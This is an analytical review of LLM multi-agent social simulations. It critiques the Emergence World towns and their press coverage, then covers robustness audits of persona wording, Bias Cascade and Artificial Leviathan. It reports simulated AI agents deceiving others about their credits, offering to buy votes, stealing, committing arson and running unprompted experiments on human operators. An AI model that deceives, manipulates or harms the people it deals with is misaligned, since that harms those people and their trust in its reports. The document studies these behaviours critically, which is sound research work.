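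Each model supplied the reasoning of a town's ten residents, who had equal votes and no leader. No model ruled a town, so the study contains no evidence on how an agent behaves in office. Much of the coverage nevertheless describes the models as rulers. Angelo (2026) describes five simulations "each governed by a different AI" in the *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Riethmüller writes in *Research simulation*, on the German technology site heise, that each model received control over a city of ten agents.

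### Ten agents and a town hall

Each town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits at a time.

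Any agent at the town hall can propose a law, which passes if 70 per cent of the agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a full town needs six more votes. A background program, the Town Hall Administrator, then carries out the decision, which may change the constitution or remove an agent. This program also runs on a language model, but it acts only when an agent submits a proposal. *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, may be referring to this program when it describes a single model watching over everything as the "spirit of the constitution".

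The ten agents have the same names, roles and personas in every town, and some of these personas encourage bad behavior. The prompt instructs Anchor, the conflict mediator, to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through "physical confrontations", and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, to "take what you can". Every agent's prompt also says that punching or intimidating others restores the agent's influence, although the next sentence says that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". All the towns had this text, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it probably increased crime wherever a model acted on it.

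The prompt did vary in one line, which reads "Your brain is powered by" followed by the name of the agent's model. Akkil and colleagues call the underlying model the sole experimental variable, but a Grok agent is also told that it is Grok and may act to match what it has learned about Grok. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* showed that a false identity in the prompt can change a model's preferences. Swapping the names would show whether they affected behavior here.

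### What happened in the five towns

The table combines figures from the paper and the company's blog post. "Crimes" are punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about four days) | 183 | "High" in the paper, 55–85% in the post |
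| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 in the post, 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent | Near or below 55% in the paper, 55–85% in the post |

The two accounts also differ on which town participated most in politics. It is the mixed town in the paper and the Claude town in the post.

Gemini's town had about as many crimes per day as Grok's, the usual example of a society destroyed by violence, yet all ten Gemini agents survived. The Chinese business site Huxiu calculates about 46 crimes a day for Grok's town and more than 45 for Gemini's in *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026). Agents die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. Thefts may have taken the credits that Grok's agents needed to recharge, but Akkil and colleagues do not trace the deaths to their causes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and died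 out because they neglected their energy. Riethmüller writes that they enacted two laws, but no agent ever voted, so no law could have passed.

Claude's clean record covers only crimes that need a special tool. Akkil and colleagues also looked for lies, and they confirmed more in the Claude town than in any other. In 18 messages there, an agent begged for a credit and claimed to have none while the town's ledger showed it still had some. Grok's town had four confirmed lies in about four days, so the daily rates were similar, at 1.2 for Claude and 1.0 for Grok.

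### One published run per model

Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the overall pattern was consistent, though the numbers varied. They publish one "representative" run per town. They do not say how many others there were, how much those differed, or how they chose the representative one.

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, such as ten Claude agents living together for 15 days without punching, robbing or burning anything, or ten Gemini agents committing hundreds of crimes and all staying alive. But it can't show that the model caused the outcome. If every town had an even chance of surviving, whichever model it used, the most likely result for the four single-model towns would be two survivals and two extinctions, which is what the published runs contain.

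Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between no crimes and 683, but crimes in the same town depend on one another. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor hit back within the same minute. Chains of punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out. The run is the unit of evidence, so the 683 crimes count as one observation of a Gemini town, which is too few to calculate a margin of error. If ten Claude towns were run and none had any crime, while Gemini towns always had hundreds of crimes, chance would no longer be a serious explanation. The unpublished runs may contain evidence like this, which would be more valuable than anything in the published ones.

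Researchers cannot repeat a run exactly, because the agents receive New York's current weather, live news and search results from the internet. The five published runs covered the same dates in spring 2026, with the same weather and news schedule, so these probably don't explain the differences between the towns, though searches may have returned different pages to different agents. A repeat in another month would have different news, even with the same random seed. Akkil and colleagues concede that long-term behaviour in such a world "cannot be cleanly attributed to any single internal feedback loop". They note that researchers can switch off the live feeds, which would be the obvious choice for a replication.

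Akkil and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their limitations section. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims. They used a single cast of ten characters and chose cheaper models over each company's best. They also accept that their measures of "crime" and "governance" are imperfect proxies.

They are less careful when they define their measure of crime, writing that a high count under identical rules shows a tendency that comes from the model and not from the environment. Huxiu draws the same conclusion, saying that what happened in each town closely matched how its model was trained.

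Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates follow the model and not the role, but the mixed town is a reason to doubt this. Of its three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, but Anchor committed only three. Anchor's rate per action was lower than that of one Grok agent and one GPT-5-mini agent. Flora and Mira, who committed nearly all the violations, were close to each other, and one run can't show whether the model, the roles or the relationship mattered most.

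### How three acts became a pattern

The most quoted finding about the mixed town is that Claude turned to crime when placed among badly behaved agents. The finding began with Kade, one of the town's two Claude agents. By the tenth day, another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole credits from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. The other Claude agent, Lovely, had none.

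In the paper, Akkil and colleagues present this as an example of "normative drift", the idea that agents take on the norms of those around them. They report that the acts made up 0.04 per cent of the two agents' actions, and they describe them as retaliation. In the company's blog post, however, they write that "Claude-based agents" adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", and suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The post refers to a single agent in the plural and omits the arson that provoked it.

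The press took the story further. Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026), a Hungarian news report, mentions some violent acts by Claude in the mixed society, though a threat and two thefts involve no physical violence. The security company Malwarebytes compares Claude to a model teenager who goes rogue and says the Claude agents "picked up the local habits". Clay Tech's *I Was Skeptical of the Headline That Only Claude Hit Zero Crime* (2026), a blog post written to question the coverage, still calls the evidence for this change clear.

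The evidence from comparing the two towns is quite weak. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate, it would have committed about 1.3, with roughly a one-in-four chance of committing none. That calculation treats the actions as independent, but Kade's three violations in the mixed town were all part of one quarrel, so the comparison is really between one episode and none. The nine other agents in the Claude town also had clean records, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger, but nobody burned down their homes, so they never faced the same provocation. Retaliating against an arsonist is also different from adopting arson as a norm, and neither Claude agent in the mixed town ever set fire to anything.

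A second story moved from one town to another as it was retold. In the blog post, Mira casts the deciding vote for its own removal and describes this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Malwarebytes adds that Mira and Flora were "romantic partners" who had burned down the town hall, a pier and an office tower. The Indian news site ThePrint describes the removal as suicide. A Romanian news article, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, places the couple, the fires and the removal in the Gemini town. That can't be right, because all ten agents in that town survived. The story fits the mixed town, where Mira and Flora ran on Gemini and seven agents died. Clay Tech noticed that the press had merged events from several towns.

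The software already supplied many of the plot's elements. "Romantic partner" is one of 20 labels that agents can give to a relationship, and the prompt urges them to hug, kiss and flirt. Agents also have a tool for arson, and the town hall can remove agents by vote. The agents combined these elements themselves, but they did not have to invent any of them. By mid-May, a database of AI incidents had an entry for the experiment, OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that does not mention the prompt.

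### Two readings of 98 per cent

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues label the town "stable deliberative governance", but on their own scale, any approval rate above 85 per cent counts as rubber-stamping.

Journalists disagreed in similar ways. Angelo calls the town a largely stable democratic society and wrongly reports the 332 votes cast as 332 votes in favour. Riethmüller sees the town as either a perfect world with only sensible laws or "a kind of GDR" (the former East German dictatorship). Spider's Web describes an exemplary democracy in which everybody agrees because agreeing is easier.

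We can't tell from the figure which of these readings is right, partly because of how the vote works. There were about 5.7 votes per proposal and only about seven votes against in the whole run. A law passes automatically at the sixth vote in favour, so up to three agents may never have voted on it, and the approval rate can depend on the order in which agents vote. Suppose seven agents support a law, including its proposer, and three oppose it. If the supporters reach the town hall first, the law passes by six votes to none, or 100 per cent approval. If the opponents get there first, it passes by six to three, or 67 per cent, which Akkil and colleagues would call healthy.

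Agents may also agree because they bargained before the vote, or because the proposals were good. The Claude town's early laws included a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. The agents' prompt includes instructions to weigh the pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything", so they were not instructed to agree.

Researchers could settle the matter with a controlled vote on pairs of laws written in the same style, one sensible and one plainly harmful, to see whether the agents can tell them apart. The repeated ballots in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* are a model for this. The existing logs might also help. If the agents who stood to lose credits under the inactivity tax voted for it, that would suggest either conformity or unusual public spirit, and their recorded reasons might show which.

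### Striking episodes in 70,000 actions

A long simulation will almost certainly contain something memorable. If an episode has probability $p$ on each agent-turn and there are $n$ turns, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an episode has a one in 1,000 chance of happening on each turn, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 turns is 99.995 per cent, and the expected number of such episodes is ten. The five towns logged 70,489 actions in total, so even an event with a chance of one in 10,000 per action would probably appear about seven times.

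The formula assumes that turns are independent, but in a simulation they aren't. Rare events tend to come in clusters, so a given kind may be missing from one run and frequent in another. But researchers and journalists would have reported many kinds of event, such as a love affair, a coup, a religion or a hunger strike. If there are 100 kinds of striking episode, each with a chance of one in a million per action, the expected total across the five towns is again about seven. Finding one of them is therefore weak evidence of how often any of them happens.

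The same two agents can even support opposite stories. The claim that Claude learned coercion from its neighbours is based on Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents in the mixed town. They are also the paper's best example of constructive behaviour. Lovely published a statistical analysis of violence in the town, which cited earlier work by Kade and made four predictions to be checked later. It also built a brick monument to the dead agents. An author could have used the same run to argue that Claude stays civilised among criminals.

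Personas also matter for interpreting Mira's experiments on the human operators, which Akkil and colleagues present in the blog post as a kind of awareness that they did not explicitly program. Mira's role description tells it to "run social experiments to understand and influence agent behavior", and its prompt says there are secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Given those instructions, experimenting on humans as well is a small step.

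### Rules, blind raters and complete logs

Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding what counts before they look at the data. This project's crime figures are inconsistent. The paper's definition covers punches, thefts and arson, but Akkil and colleagues also include intimidation on the project's GitHub page. The paper's breakdown by agent counts Kade's threat as a violation, although the caption lists only punches, thefts and arson. The mixed town has 237 crimes in that breakdown, 352 in the blog post and 600 in the raw output of an automatic classifier, which also counts lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one part and 56 in another.

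The towns' overall labels have a similar problem. Akkil and colleagues assigned these themselves, using a written rubric, but did not always follow it. They classed GPT-5-mini's town as "dysfunction without governance", which requires an intact population, even though all its agents were dead. The mixed town also meets the definition of "collapse", because fewer than half its agents remained. Under a strict reading, three of the five towns collapsed, and the claim that each model produced its own kind of society looks much weaker.

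Blinding would help with such judgements. Two or more raters would independently label each town from logs with the models' names removed, and the researchers would report how often the raters agreed. A rater may still recognise a model's style. Akkil and colleagues plan to use Gemini 2.5 Flash for the labelling and compare its labels with their own. That would make the method easier to repeat, but Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the same family as the model in one of the towns.

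Rates are more informative than episodes because they have a denominator. "Claude agents turned to theft" and "one of two Claude agents stole twice in 4,122 actions" describe the same log, but only the second lets a reader judge how common theft was. Dead agents can't commit crimes, so in towns where agents die, the number of agent-days is also a useful denominator.

The search for lies is the best part of the study in this respect. A classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged suspicious actions, and Akkil and colleagues compared every flag with the credit ledger and other records. They confirmed 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, rejected seven and could not check nine. Some of the rejected flags, there and in other towns, were honest complaints about real crimes. The check also showed that agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes but only two such trades took place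 across all five towns, so someone who read only the conversations would have overestimated the town's corruption.

Even confirmed counts can be misleading. The Claude town's 29 flags come from only about six episodes, because a false plea to five neighbours counts as five flags. Of the 29, 11 were for experiments that the agents openly declared to be deceptive.

### What exploratory towns are good for

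People usually defend such projects as explorations. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) makes this case for a similar project, AI Village, in which 27 agents work on shared goals for eight hours a day. It describes the project as "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. A field site can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. A short fishing game could not have shown an agent retaliating after losing its home, because the agents in the game have no homes.

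Researchers could next turn the episode into an experiment. They could start 50 short runs in which another agent burns down Kade's home and 50 without the fire, then repeat both sets with each model playing Kade. Emergence World already lets operators stage shocks and introduce a malicious agent, so this would cost far less than another set of 15-day towns.

Akkil and colleagues also deserve credit for publishing their prompts, tool descriptions, rubric and classifier's errors, because most of the objections above depend on that material. According to the paper, they also release the environment's configuration and the logs, though in mid-June 2026 the project's GitHub page still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon". The promised logs cover only the representative runs, so readers can't use them to check whether the other runs turned out the same way.

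No independent rerun or reanalysis of the logs seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Emergence AI has announced a second season with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but no results seem to be available yet. Because every model will change, a different outcome would not show whether the first season's results were reliable. Testing that would require running the original models again.

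The company also has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions. It ends its blog post by arguing that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. In these systems, software with mathematically proven properties blocks forbidden actions regardless of the model's output. According to Clay Tech, this kind of control layer is Emergence AI's main product. This is a reason to check whether the experiment supports the conclusion, though, as Clay Tech also says, it doesn't suggest that anyone invented data.

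The experiment offers little support for the claim, reported in *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, that telling an AI not to do something is not enough. All five towns relied on written prohibitions for punching, theft and arson, so there was no town where these actions were blocked for comparison. The Claude agents committed none of these crimes under written rules alone, which counts against the claim. Agents could burn buildings only because the designers had given them a tool for it, so removing the tool would end the arson by definition. A useful test would block all three criminal tools in the Gemini town and see whether its agents found other ways to harm one another, such as lying about their credits or voting to delete their rivals.

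## How memory and agent architecture change the outcome

All five towns in Emergence World ran on the same scaffold, so comparing them cannot show how the scaffold affected the results. The scaffold determines what each agent remembers, who speaks first and how the prompt presents the agent's character, and any of these may affect who leads and how. In one game, just reformatting a persona from prose into a bulleted list lowered cooperation from 98 per cent to 23 per cent.

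### How software can keep a leader in office

Suppose that five agents elect a leader every month and that the software breaks ties by drawing lots. Emma wins the first three elections:

| Election | Votes for Emma | Kate | Noah | Jack | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Emma |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Emma, by lot |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Emma, by lot |

Before the fourth election, the software has to give the voters a record of the first three. If it stores a full log, they see the whole table, but if it stores a summary, they may see only "Emma has won all three elections", which is also accurate.

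Jack has voted for himself each time. He would like Kate to replace Emma, but he would rather back the likely winner than waste his vote. If he reads the full log, he sees that Kate has tied with Emma twice and needs one more vote, so he votes for Kate and she wins 3–2. If he reads only a summary, Kate looks hopeless, so he votes for Emma and she wins 3–2. Everyone's preferences and past votes are the same in both cases. After Emma's win, the next summary will list four straight victories for her, and even a voter who reads the full log will see that she won a majority.

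Memory retrieval can have the same effect without a summary. Smallville gives the highest recency scores to the memories an agent retrieved most recently, so if each election brings back the memory of Emma's last victory, that memory's score stays high. After 30 days (720 game hours) without retrieval, a broken promise has a recency score of $0.995^{720}\approx 0.03$, compared with 0.89 for a victory that the voter recalled yesterday. The promise can still reach the prompt if its importance and relevance scores are high enough.

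Speaking order also affects how much influence the leader appears to have. If the leader always speaks first, the second speaker responds to the leader's plan, and the third reads both the plan and the response. Agents that tend to repeat what they have just read will agree with the plan, and the software will then store a record that the group adopted it. In the Hierarchical Game, the incumbent always speaks first.

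Emma's long rule would meet the definition of entrenchment, since neither chance nor her performance explains it, even though she has done nothing to hold on to power. Researchers have only partly tested how often this happens with real models.

### Two papers, one body of evidence

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the tests of whether it survives changes to the simulation. They published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, in October.

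The May and October papers should count as one body of evidence, not as a finding and an independent replication. They have the same four authors, the same two simulations, 30 runs per condition and nearly the same models. The October paper describes the earlier results as a selection from the same simulation settings. The main effect is 76 percentage points in one paper and 75.2 in the other. The October paper is not formally a revision, however, and a note in the May paper calls it a separate study.

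The first simulation is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns five and the other player nothing. Ye and colleagues changed the prompt's persona format, game description and presentation of past rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of the same model played each other. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

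| Component changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The persona was written as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. Each version told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stay competitive. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of its choices with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the list. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 to 88 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

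The prose and the list don't match perfectly, though, because the prose mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line. The list and the table are a cleaner comparison because they contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal". Switching from the list to the table raised cooperation by 74 points for GPT-5.2 and 63 for Claude, but changed Gemini's by less than half a point. Layout therefore had a large effect on two models, while Gemini's 36-point change probably came from the wording. AgentElect's personas might also have had different effects in another layout.

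The descriptions of the game allow another, apparently unplanned, comparison. Calling the two actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over the standard labels, so cooperation with the standard labels was at most 80.7 per cent. The same prose persona had produced 98.2 per cent in the persona experiment. The published instructions may explain the gap, because one experiment tells the agent to maximise its total points and the other asks it to choose a "reasonable action". Few researchers would think to report such a difference.

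It made little difference whether agents saw past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. Only GPT-5.2 changed significantly. This is mildly reassuring about studies that give their agents a complete record. But all four versions contained every round, whereas the summary of Emma's elections left out the tallies. Ye and colleagues did not test this game with software that discards part of the history.

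### When the opponent can react

Ye and colleagues also measured whether interaction makes the persona effect larger. They let each model play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They averaged the size of the effect over these four opponents and subtracted it from the effect between two copies of the model:

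$$A = |\Delta_{\text{copy}}| - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o=1}^{4}|\Delta_o|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in cooperation when the persona's format changes. A positive $A$ means that interaction amplified the effect. The table gives the two effects in percentage points.

| Change of format | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | Fixed strategies | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
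| Prose to list | Copy of itself | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Prose to table | Fixed strategies | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose to table | Copy of itself | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing from prose to a list in three model families and reduced it in DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the payoffs suggest a possible reason. GPT-5.2's average payoff fell by 1.48 points a round, which implies that rounds of mutual defection became about 73 percentage points more common. Two agents that react to each other can get stuck in mutual defection, because each sees the other defect and has a reason to defect again. Three of the four fixed strategies never react, so a change in one player's behaviour is less likely to spread.

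DeepSeek's payoff fell by only 0.013 points, the drop that eight extra lone defections in 300 rounds would produce with no net increase in mutual defection. Its agents seem to have tolerated occasional defections, so these did not escalate. This explanation fits the averages, but checking it would require the order of moves in each run.

The instructions may also have affected the result. Agents facing a fixed strategy are told that the opponent follows a fixed policy, while agents facing a copy are told that the other player is a model with the same prompt framing. The two conditions therefore differ both in what agents are told about the opponent and in whether the opponent can react. *The AI in the Mirror* found that telling models they were playing against themselves could change how much they contributed.

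Interaction shrank the effect of changing from prose to a table in GPT-5.2 and Claude, amplified it in Gemini and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek. The pattern of three models against one therefore doesn't hold for this change, and whether interaction amplifies a persona effect depends on the format as well as the model.

Testing an agent against a single opponent can be misleading. In May, Ye and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 earned two points a round more with a persona written as a table than with one written as prose when its opponent always cooperated. Defecting on such an opponent earns five points and cooperating earns three, so GPT-5.2 must have always cooperated under the prose persona and always defected under the table persona. Yet against a copy of itself, it cooperated about 97 per cent of the time under the table persona. Under the list persona it did nearly the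 opposite, defecting in about 27 per cent of rounds against the constant cooperator and 77 per cent against its copy.

If one researcher tested only the first opponent and another tested only the second, they would disagree about which persona was ruthless. This matters for leadership because subordinates often cannot retaliate. An agent that shares fairly with its equals may not share fairly with agents that have to accept its decisions.

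### A network with well-connected agents

The second simulation is a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, agents can post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions that were between agents with the same opinion. They also calculated a score called stance assortativity, which is 0 when such interactions are as common as expected by chance and 1 when agents interact only with those who share their opinion.

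When the personas were rewritten from bullets into prose, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1 per cent. The second figure needs a baseline, because two runs with identical personas would also differ somewhat by chance, and the measure counts decisions with no target in either version as disagreements. The effect on the group is clearer. Interaction across opinion groups rose by 5.2 points and assortativity fell by 0.194. The same change had the opposite effect on interaction across groups with DeepSeek V4 Flash, reducing it by 7.4 points.

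Extending the agents' memory window from two rounds to four raised assortativity by between 0.06 and 0.09 in Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but had no detectable effect in GPT-5.2. This is better evidence for a memory effect than the prisoner's dilemma provides, because the longer window gave agents more information rather than the same information in a different layout.

Some of the GPT-5.2 results changed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, showing ten posts instead of five changed assortativity by only 0.001, while more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. The papers use different statistical tests, but that cannot explain why the estimates changed. Neither paper explains the change, so the smaller effects deserve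 less trust than the persona-format result.

The closest thing to a leader in these experiments is a well-connected agent. In May, Ye and colleagues changed which opinion group held the best-connected positions while keeping the number of connections the same. The share of interactions within opinion groups was 0.759 when supporters of regulation held these positions and 0.690 when opponents did. But a well-connected agent only reaches more neighbours, and cannot set a quota, punish anyone or lose an election.

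### Auditing a claim about leaders

To organise such tests, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. It has eight design dimensions, which change the simulated system, and five representation dimensions, which change only how the prompt presents it. Their examples don't include leaders, but the dimensions apply easily to simulations that do.

| Type | Dimension | A possible test in a leadership study |
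|---|---|---|
| Design | Model | Run the same election on another model |
| Design | Agent specification | Remove the leader's persona |
| Design | Internal state and reasoning | Remove the monthly reflection |
| Design | Memory and time | Replace the log of votes with a summary |
| Design | Interaction rules | Forbid private messages |
| Design | Intervention | Announce a penalty earlier |
| Design | Environment | Change who can see the catches |
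| Design | Population | Use 20 agents instead of eight |
| Representation | Format | Write the persona as a table |
| Representation | Order of instructions | Move the leader's name within the prompt |
| Representation | Wording | Call the king "Agent D" |
| Representation | Context | Show the same votes as sentences |
| Representation | Sequence | Change which candidate speaks first |

An accompanying form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps. Researchers first state the claim. They then list the changes they will make and decide whether each is relevant to the phenomenon. Before seeing results, they register the alternatives, the number of runs and what would count as preserving the claim. They then report the effects with their uncertainty, and limit the claim to what the tests support.

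The possible verdicts on a claim are "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" and "inconclusive". For example, one claim is that incumbents in the Hierarchical Game win more often than their performance explains. If this happened only when the post carried a salary, the claim would be scope-limited, because pay is a real feature of political office. If this stopped happening when the software shuffled the agents' numbers, the claim would be implementation-sensitive.

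The weak point is the decision about relevance. Speaking first might be an accident of the software, or it might be one way real chairs keep control of a meeting. TRAILS lists turn order under both design and representation. Someone who wanted to save a finding could call an inconvenient result a condition of the theory. Registering the decision in advance makes this harder, but the decision could still be wrong.

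The two papers also reach different verdicts on whether an echo chamber forms in their own social network. The May paper rates the claim scope-limited, because the share of interactions within opinion groups rose above one half only in the more clustered networks. The October paper rates it inconclusive, because the analysis had no stated threshold for an echo chamber. The claim that leaders entrench themselves needs a similar threshold before anyone can audit it.

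Ye and colleagues propose matching the extent of an audit to the claim a study makes, in response to the objection that full audits require too many resources. A study that only suggests a possibility needs modest checks, a claim about causes needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. They suggest starting with the components most closely tied to the proposed cause. For a claim about incumbency, that would mean checking memory and speaking order before, say, the size of the lake.

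### One instruction, five paraphrases

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, found that wording also matters across a much wider range of simulations. They built 30 simulations of classic social experiments, each comparing groups that differ in one social factor. Their score is the share of results that point in the same direction as the human study minus the share that point in the wrong direction, so it runs from −1 to 1.

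GLM-5.3 scored highest of eight models, at 0.453. Zheng and colleagues then tested five paraphrases of the instruction that sets up the agents' roles, changing nothing else, and reported the worst and best results. The figures are averages over five groups of sampled agents.

| Role instruction | Right direction (of 30) | No effect | Wrong direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.453 |
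| Worst paraphrase | 16.2 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.220 |
| Best paraphrase | 22.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.593 |

The paraphrases differed by 0.373, more than the 0.313 between the best and worst of the eight models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the best and worst of five attempts will differ somewhat by chance. The improvement is uncertain, because its confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.287 does not account for this selection. The decline is better supported, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.047.

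Other changes made no significant difference. Adding historical material about the experiments gave a score of 0.413, and doubling the number of agents gave 0.520. Telling the model its own correct or incorrect prediction of the result raised the score only to 0.520. But with 30 tasks, the intervals are too wide to rule out moderate effects.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that studying agents one at a time cannot show how a group will behave. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random. The first then repeats its choice, while the second sees that choice and either copies it or picks the opposite. Each agent picks each number half the time whether the second copies or opposes, so their individual records look the same. But their second choices always match if the second agent copies and never match if it opposes. A voter who copies the incumbent's supporters and one who opposes them could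 likewise look the same in a test of single ballots.

Across 30 experiments, simulations matched human results less closely when more steps separated the cause from the outcome. Many leadership findings involve long chains, in which an election changes the leader's conduct, the conduct changes the group, and the group votes again. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the length of the chain may not be the cause of the poorer scores. Matching human results is also a different goal from learning how AI leaders behave. An instruction most researchers would consider routine can reverse the direction of a group effect, and this is the useful result for leadership studies.

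### Memory and a simulated sovereign

*Artificial Leviathan*, a 2024 experiment by Dai, Zhang and colleagues, simulated a society with a ruler and included tests of memory, whereas the robustness audits and *Bias Cascade* were not designed to test leadership. The experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is of historical interest and is not evidence about current models.

In a simulation by Dai and colleagues, nine agents needed food to survive. Each day they could farm, trade, donate or rob one another. A victim could resist or concede, and conceding meant letting the robber take its goods in future in return for protection. At first, robbery made up more than 60 per cent of actions. In all four baseline runs, the other agents eventually all submitted to a single agent. In the run described in detail, this happened on day 21. Robbery then fell, while farming and trade increased. The researchers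 compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by handing authority to a sovereign.

The simulation's rules explain much of the group's move towards a single ruler. The prompt describes conceding as a permanent contract, and the software does not let subordinates refuse a robbery by their superior, so submission can accumulate but never reverse. Because the sovereign cannot lose office, the simulation also provides no evidence about entrenchment. The prompts gave the agents a desire for peace and social status, so their motives for submitting did not arise spontaneously.

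Dai and colleagues varied several settings and ran each variation three times. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. With shorter memories, they took longer to unite under one ruler, more than 90 days on average, and the delay was greatest when they remembered only the previous day. A plausible reason for the delay is that an agent has to remember several defeats before it concludes that resistance is hopeless. Agents with longer memories also farmed more and robbed less before anyone conceded.

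Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate made the increase in accepted trades after a concession about one and a half times as large as in the baseline, perhaps because subordinates no longer remembered the robberies. Changing the population from nine agents to five or 15 had no strong effect on the agents' choices.

The largest change came from top P, a setting that restricts a model to its more probable words and represents nothing about the society. When Dai and colleagues lowered it, the agents took longer to accept a common ruler or never did, and at 0.5 they only robbed and resisted. With more randomness, some agents chose actions that did not exist, such as "party" and "inherit". Three runs per setting are too few to measure these effects precisely, but they show that the same model did not produce a common ruler under every setting.

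## Which model was tested, and with what settings

A name such as "GPT-4o" does not reveal settings like top P, and it leaves open several other things that can change an agent's behaviour. To repeat an experiment, another researcher needs to know six of them:

- **Snapshot.** A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. OpenAI released at least three snapshots of GPT-4o in 2024. The undated name is an alias, which OpenAI can point at a different snapshot without changing the name.
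- **Provider.** This is the company whose computers run the model. Anyone can download DeepSeek V3, so several companies host it, and some store its numbers less precisely to save memory.
- **Reasoning setting.** Some models write hidden "thinking" text before they answer, and users can often limit it or switch it off.
- **Temperature.** If a request leaves this out, the provider's default applies.
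- **System prompt.** Researchers usually write their own. In a chat app, the company adds instructions that users don't see and can change them at any time.
- **Date.** Providers update their software and filters, so even the same snapshot may run differently a year later.

GPT-4o appears in AgentElect, SovSim and the Hierarchical Game, but not with the same settings. The table shows what each paper discloses.

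| | AgentElect | SovSim | Hierarchical Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Snapshot names | None | None | None |
| Provider | "Public API services" | Commercial services, unnamed | OpenRouter, host unnamed |
| Date of access | Not given | Not given | June 2026 |
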